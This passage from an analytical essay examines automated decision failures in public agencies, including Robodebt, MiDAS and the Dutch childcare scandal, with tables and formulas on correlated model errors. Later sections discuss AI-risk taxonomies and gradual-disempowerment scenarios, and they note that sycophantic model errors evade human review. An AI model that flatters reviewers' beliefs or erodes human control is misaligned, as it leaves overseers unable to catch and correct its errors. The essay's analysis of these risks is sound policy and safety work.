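A smaller team costs much less but can't take over quickly. One or two employees could handle a tenth of the appeals by hand. If the agency then had to switch off the model for six months, they would decide 2,500 appeals while another 22,500 waited. The agency would have to bring in more people or choose which appeals to delay. The small team would still know how to decide appeals by hand and could train others. If its members also rated their appeals without seeing the model's answers, the resulting 5,000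 comparisons a year would be more than enough to detect a bias of two percentage points.

Returning to manual work does not help when employees follow the same bad rule as the computer. Michigan's examiners, for example, also averaged people's wages. Employees make other mistakes too, and will probably make more when they return to a task after two years away.

The right to inspect a model lets an agency look for faults before they do harm. The Pentagon already had a version of this right. Its testers, unsupervised by Anthropic, gave Claude prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Such tests require skilled staff and realistic cases, which a small benefits office may not have. The tests can miss faults that are rare or appear only with unusual files, and they can't reveal errors in data the agency adds later. An agency that finds a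 fault usually can't repair the model itself, because only the supplier can retrain most commercial models.

Xavier proposes that agencies decide in advance which incidents will automatically suspend a system, and that they review their dependence on suppliers every three or six months. Such a rule could prevent the long arguments that kept Robodebt running. But officials will be tempted to override it if a suspension would stop people's payments. An agency can test whether its rule is realistic by switching the model off for a few days during a quiet period and seeing which work stops.

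## What the cases share, and whether the two risks can be separated

An agency that can switch off its model for a few days can also stop an error quickly once it decides to. The cases differ in that ability, in what went wrong, in who checked the output, and in who had to show that the output was wrong.

| Case | System | First error | Human review | Who had to prove the error | Detection time | Fallback |
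|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | Spread a year's income evenly | Earlier inquiry by officials removed | Recipients | Over 4½ years | Investigating each mismatch |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | Averaged income, treated silence as fraud | None for automatic findings | Claimants | About 22 months | Examiners, after large staff cuts |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Learned score | Scored people on nationality | Officials checked files without knowing why | Parents | Over 5 years | Other ways to select files |
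| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Learned score | Biased selection | Employee examined flagged files | The city | Found during pilot | Caseworkers' existing process |
| Death benefits, VA | Fixed rules | Left evidence out of decisions | None for approvals | Auditors | Over 5½ years | Staff in Philadelphia |
| Treatment requests, Medicare | Companies' software | Denials that contradicted records, cause unknown | Clinician for every denial | Doctors and patients | Unknown | Paying without prior approval |
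| Contract reviews, VA | Language model | Judged contracts by their first pages | Staff, thoroughness disputed | Staff who wanted to keep a contract | Unknown | Asking the officials responsible |
| Football ban, England | Language model | Invented a match | Advisory group accepted the police account | Outsiders, after a leak | 80 days to a correction | Police intelligence staff |
| Ship's cargo, US military | Language model | Misidentified the cargo | Officials, shortly before the operation | The military | Caught before boarding | Analyst reading the manifest |
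| School strike, Minab | Target database, AI's role unproven | Outdated entry | Optional vetting, warnings bypassed | Nobody outside could | About 7 years | Vetting by people |

How long an error lasted had little to do with how complicated the system was. The four errors that lasted more than four years involved two sets of fixed rules, a risk score and an old database. In each case, someone in or near the government raised the problem early, and the error continued because nobody with the power to fix it did so.

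Every agency also had some way to do the work without the system, so having a fallback explains little of the difference in harm by itself. Amsterdam stands out because it had planned in advance to compare its model with the old process before deciding whether to adopt it. The least harm occurred in Amsterdam and in the ship incident, where the institution itself had to establish that the output was sound before relying on it fully.

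Ten cases can't prove any of this. They differ in many ways, and they are known because a court, an auditor or a reporter documented them. An error that a clerk fixes within a week seldom leads to a public inquiry, so the table probably makes early correction look rarer than it is.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose an agency makes N decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two decisions have a correlation r. If r is 0, an error in one decision says nothing about the others. If r is 1, the decisions are all right or all wrong together. Then:

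expected number of errors = N × p

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 100,000 decisions and an error rate of 2%, the agency should expect 2,000 errors whatever the correlation r. The correlation does affect the variance, because each decision forms a pair with each of the other N − 1, and every pair adds a little to the spread. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year departs from the average.

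| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 445 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 3,130 |

A correlation of 0.05 between errors would be hard to notice in any two files. One wrong decision raises the chance that another is wrong from 2% to about 7%. Over 100,000 decisions a year, though, this correlation makes the standard deviation of the yearly error count larger than its average. Because the count can't fall below zero, most years must be better than average and a few must be far worse. Ten years with 1,000 errors each and an eleventh with 12,000 would fit these figures closely. If the errors were independent, almost every year would have between 1,900 and 2,100.

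A model can therefore make no more mistakes overall than a group of officials, and make fewer in ten years out of eleven, yet make far more in its worst year than they do in theirs. An agency that tests the model in one of those ten years will find an error rate of 1% and may conclude that it has halved its mistakes.

Officials' errors are correlated too, but usually in smaller clusters. If 100 officials decide 1,000 cases each, and each official's errors correlate at 0.05 with one another but not with colleagues' errors, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is about 316, a tenth of the figure for a single model. That advantage disappears if the officials share a bad manual, as Michigan's examiners did when they averaged wages.

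Using one model doesn't automatically make its errors highly correlated, either. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's errors on different questions go together. When Ali drew each answer independently, the errors showed no detectable pattern. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or a prompt with the same worked examples. An agency will normally use the same prompt for every file, and its files resemble one another much more than benchmark questions do.

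Missing text can have the same effect as a bad prompt. Contracts and manuals often give an ordinary word a special meaning that they define in only one place. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three language models questions that depended on such definitions, with and without the defining passage. Without it, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither the repetition nor their stated confidence reliably revealed the error. A benefits law may define "income" or "partner" in its own way, and if the model doesn't receive that definition, asking it again would probably just produce the same wrong answer.

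### The case for a single system

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends using one algorithm for all decisions of a given kind. Critics worry that such an algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan, who focus mainly on hiring, reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank applicants, so the same number of people end up without a job. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from a single ranking.

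Their first answer fits some government decisions and not others. The Dutch benefits office checked as many files as its staff could handle, so a bad score changed who came under suspicion more than how many people did. But staff capacity doesn't limit the number of debt notices or benefit refusals in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if employers instead hired everyone above a fixed score, a person would have a better chance of being hired with several algorithms than with one. Most benefits similarly go to everyone who meets a fixed standard, and someone wrongly refused a pension usually can't apply to another pension office.

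The point about finding bias is stronger, because an auditor who examines one rule has examined every decision made under it. That is how VA's auditors could learn so much from 160 cases. But the early warnings in Australia and the Netherlands show that an error can last for years even when it is easy to find.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single system may learn less. In one of their simulations, people choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares the same record, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option. Groups that keep separate records identify the better option more often. Combining the groups' information in one system can work as well or better, though they doubt that this is always practical. An agency that inspects only the people its model suspects has a similar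 problem, because it never finds out about the rest.

### Different models, same mistakes

Agencies could try to lower the correlation by buying different models, but each may sensibly choose the most accurate model on the market, which would leave them all with the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone then fails together.

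Agencies that choose different models may still end up with similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. Buying more accurate models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more correlated.

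Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Someone who applies to several public programs could likewise be rejected by all of them, even if the agencies had bought different software.

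The test most relevant to public administration is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, lower than the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Administrative law was one of the two weakest areas.

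These models worked from memory, and some of the hardest questions concerned documents they hadn't received. An agency would supply the statute, which should prevent many of the errors, and newer models have since appeared. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a vote among models as a legal check.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information such a vote contains:

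effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator has the same form as the term that increases the variance of an agency's errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models with the same accuracy.

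Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three such sets of questions. The comparison favors people because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

If two models each get 4% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a correlation of 0.39 means that the second would repeat about 41% of the first one's errors. In 100,000 decisions, both models would make the same mistake about 1,660 times, and no disagreement would alert the staff. A second model is still worth having because it would expose most of the first one's errors, but it is a much weaker check than one might expect from a different supplier's model.

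Average correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often all the models fail together. Three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two, and yet all three may fail together on a quarter of the cases or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few shared failures. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get those 17 problems right.

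Programming shows a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by language models gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Mixing models helped more than sampling one model repeatedly.

Some reported correlations between models' errors are too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting 568 events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so all three models' errors for an event contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases and found none, but the test was too small to rule out a modest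 effect.

### A formula for the harm

Correlation affects how badly a single year can go. For a systematic error that is already running, a simpler formula gives the number of wrong decisions that reach people:

harm = decisions per month × error rate × share of errors that review misses × months until correction

An agency that makes 20,000 decisions a month with a 2% error rate produces 400 errors a month. If reviewers miss half of them and the agency corrects the cause after six months, 1,200 wrong decisions take effect. If reviewers miss 90% and the correction takes 36 months, 12,960 take effect, even though the model is the same. With the better review and faster correction, the model's error rate would have to reach 21.6% for that many wrong decisions to take effect.

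No specific share of the 12,960 can be attributed to the model, and comparing the model with one that makes half as many errors shows why.

| Error rate | Half missed, 6 months | 90% missed, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6,480 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 12,960 |

Suppose the careless agency makes both improvements, and wrong decisions fall from 12,960 to 600. If it replaces the model first, the new model seems to prevent 6,480 wrong decisions and the better checks another 5,880. If it improves the checks first, they seem to prevent 11,760, which leaves only 600 for the model. The split depends on the order because each wrong decision needed both an error and a failure to stop it, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between the two.

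The formula does allow another kind of separation, because an agency can measure its error rate separately from the share of errors its review misses. Halving either one halves the harm. Making a model more accurate therefore reduces harm at any agency that uses it, and helps the most people where the checks are worst.

The formula leaves out how much harm each error does. VA's defective letters far outnumbered its improper payments, but most of the letters did the survivors little harm, while one Dutch decision could bankrupt a family. The formula also counts months, so it is a poor fit for rare, irreversible acts such as the Minab strike.

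### When one factor changes another

The calculation assumes that each number stays the same when the others change, which is often untrue. The error rate, for example, depends partly on managers, who can raise it. Corrections to the prompt for the veterans' contract tool were aimed only at getting more cancellations. CMS refused to delay its Medicare program when one company warned that its software wasn't ready. In the Netherlands, the model learned what counted as an error from examples that included officials' strict decisions.

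Sycophancy links the model's errors to the reviewing official's beliefs, which makes the errors harder to catch. Suppose half of the 400 monthly errors agree with what the official already believes. If the official misses 90% of those and half of the others, review misses 70% of all errors, and 1,680 wrong decisions take effect in six months instead of 1,200. The number rises even though the model's error rate and the official's general diligence haven't changed, because more of the errors are ones the official is unlikely to check.

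Review also affects detection time. Reviewers who catch half the errors see 200 a month and have a good chance of spotting a pattern, but those who catch a tenth see only 40. If nobody collects the corrections, the agency may learn nothing even from the 200, a risk VA took when it stopped reviewing its employees' overrides.

A more accurate model could increase the harm. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, miss 90% of them instead of half. With fewer complaints, the agency takes 12 months to find the cause instead of six. The number of wrong decisions that get past review then rises from 1,200 to 2,160. These figures are hypothetical, and none of the agencies in the table measured such an effect, but the possibility is a reason to test reviewers again after every improvement to the model.

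### Categories for choosing remedies

Many researchers separate technical risk from structural risk because the two require different work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about much more powerful AI, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Adversarial users and adversarial models require different defenses, and under the paper's definition of structural risk, no single agent is at fault. The paper states that the categories overlap. It focuses on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often need individually designed solutions.

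Xavier makes a similar case for government and argues that separating malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks stops officials from treating very different problems as one, since some justify immediate safeguards while others call for monitoring. Xavier would then classify each use by its sector and by how easily the agency can reverse an error, which accounts for some of what the harm formula omits.

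These categories work well as a checklist for the cases. Michigan needed both intact records and a different rule for unanswered forms, and anyone who considered only one category would have missed half the remedies.

The categories are much less useful for sorting whole cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for unintentional failures that happen despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Misuse requires people to cause harm deliberately, and misalignment requires a system to knowingly act against its developers' intentions. Robodebt meets none of these definitions. It was not misalignment, because the software did what officials wanted. It was not misuse, because the officials wanted savings, not harm. It was not an accident, because ignoring legal advice is not a reasonable safety practice. It also does not fit DeepMind's structural category,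 because investigators found individuals at fault.

Robodebt also shows that an agency can do enormous harm without any technical fault. In the ship incident, a serious technical fault did no physical harm because officials checked in time. Either risk can therefore occur without the other, but agencies run into trouble when they use this as a reason to put off addressing one of them.

Older industries have mostly stopped doing that, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). The paper argues that AI developers should manage organizations and culture as part of safety, as other high-risk fields do. Its examples include a health model that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The paper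 also warns against risk management done for its own sake. VA's checklist for automated decisions came close to this, since it mostly confirmed that the software had followed its own rules.

### Accidents, misuse and negligence

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the older division between accident and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger is writing about AI that could cause human extinction, but the argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger argues that the word "accident" excuses people who should have known better and that "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who put others at risk for a large benefit to themselves.

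Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and that it is useful to distinguish an AI disaster its makers wanted from one they didn't. Byrnes still agreed that accident and misuse don't cover all the possibilities. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving term because it suggests that no person or organization did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another reader said the categories help people choose remedies, giving the example that safety protocols prevent some gun deaths and laws prevent others. Krueger conceded that the categories may help in very limited contexts.

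The welfare cases support Krueger's point about the missing middle. Few of the officials involved wanted to hurt anyone, but most of the harms could have been foreseen. The cases also support Shah's warning, because a purely structural account of Robodebt could leave out the two officials whom investigators blamed for misleading others.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, avoids the problem by treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a separate set of risks. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. This matches the arithmetic, in which we can measure the effect of changing a factor but can't assign it a share of the total. Clarke later went further and called the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction,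 because failures often mix malice, incompetence and incentives.

A comment below the post suggests a scale from law that may serve agencies better. It runs from intent, through side effects that somebody knew would or might happen, to negligence and finally to accidents that nobody could have expected. The levels differ mostly in what people knew, which can change while the error stays the same. For example, the missing evidence in VA's death benefit decisions might have passed for an oversight until an analyst reported it. A long detection time therefore often does more than increase the number of victims, because an error that began innocently becomes harder to excuse with each warning.

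### Feedback loops

Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) groups structural risks by whether they begin with social conditions or with an AI system, and adds a category for harmful feedback loops. Kilian admits that asking which came first is a chicken-and-egg problem, and thinks the interactions between the two are often more dangerous than whatever started them.

Kilian gives intelligence analysis as one example. Agencies collect far more data than people can read, so they have a strong incentive to let AI choose what deserves attention. Its choices then influence what analysts study, and the AI uses their reports in making later choices. Eventually it may be unclear whether the government or the software is setting the priorities. Kilian also describes how competition over AI makes governments dependent on a few large companies, a problem the Pentagon encountered when it tried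 to drop Claude.

A feedback loop can do damage even if the model never changes. Suppose an agency's model makes 4,800 errors a year and reviewers catch half. Managers see 2,400 recorded errors and cut the review staff by a quarter. The next year reviewers catch 1,800, which looks like progress, so the managers cut the remaining staff by a quarter and recorded errors fall to 1,350. Over the same period, the errors that reach the public rise from 2,400 to 3,450.

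Some of the cases contain parts of such loops, but none contains a complete one. In Birmingham, a request for more justification produced a letter with more false claims. Dutch officials' decisions trained the model that chose their next files, but the nationality indicator faded, which is some evidence against a runaway loop. Robodebt did its harm without a loop, because a bad rule applied at high volume was enough. Kilian's account is mainly a framework with scenarios, and it doesn't measure how strong any loop is. An agency can still use it to ask which of its own numbers would improve if its checks got worse.

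### Disempowerment without a misaligned system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the most ambitious structural argument, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Each step could follow from ordinary incentives, and the result could still be an existential catastrophe.

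*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that governments respond to their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to respond. The paper compares this to states that live on oil income and need their citizens' support less. The comparison is suggestive, but the pattern is far from a law, since Norway has plenty of oil and a responsive government.

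*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this long-term scenario to the way people use language models now. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values. The paper also notes that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and pervasive than the loss of control it studies in individual users.

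Critics question how the steps connect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two of these gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalls or societies react, the later steps may never come.

The cases support some of the early steps. In Australia and Michigan, automation meant that staff time no longer limited the number of accusations, and people found it harder to reach an official who could help. Neither program involved misaligned AI. Most of the people harmed had little economic power, which fits the worry that governments neglect people they don't need.

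The later history fits the economic argument less well. Benefit recipients won in court, a newly elected Australian government opened an inquiry, and the childcare scandal brought down a Dutch cabinet. None of this depended on the victims' value as workers. The remedies came years late and left many losses unrepaired, but they show that votes and lawsuits can move governments more than the economic argument tends to imply. They also required judges and investigators to reconstruct what the software had done. That was feasible with a rule that divides income by 26, but it would be much harder with thousands of language model judgments that nobody had recorded properly.
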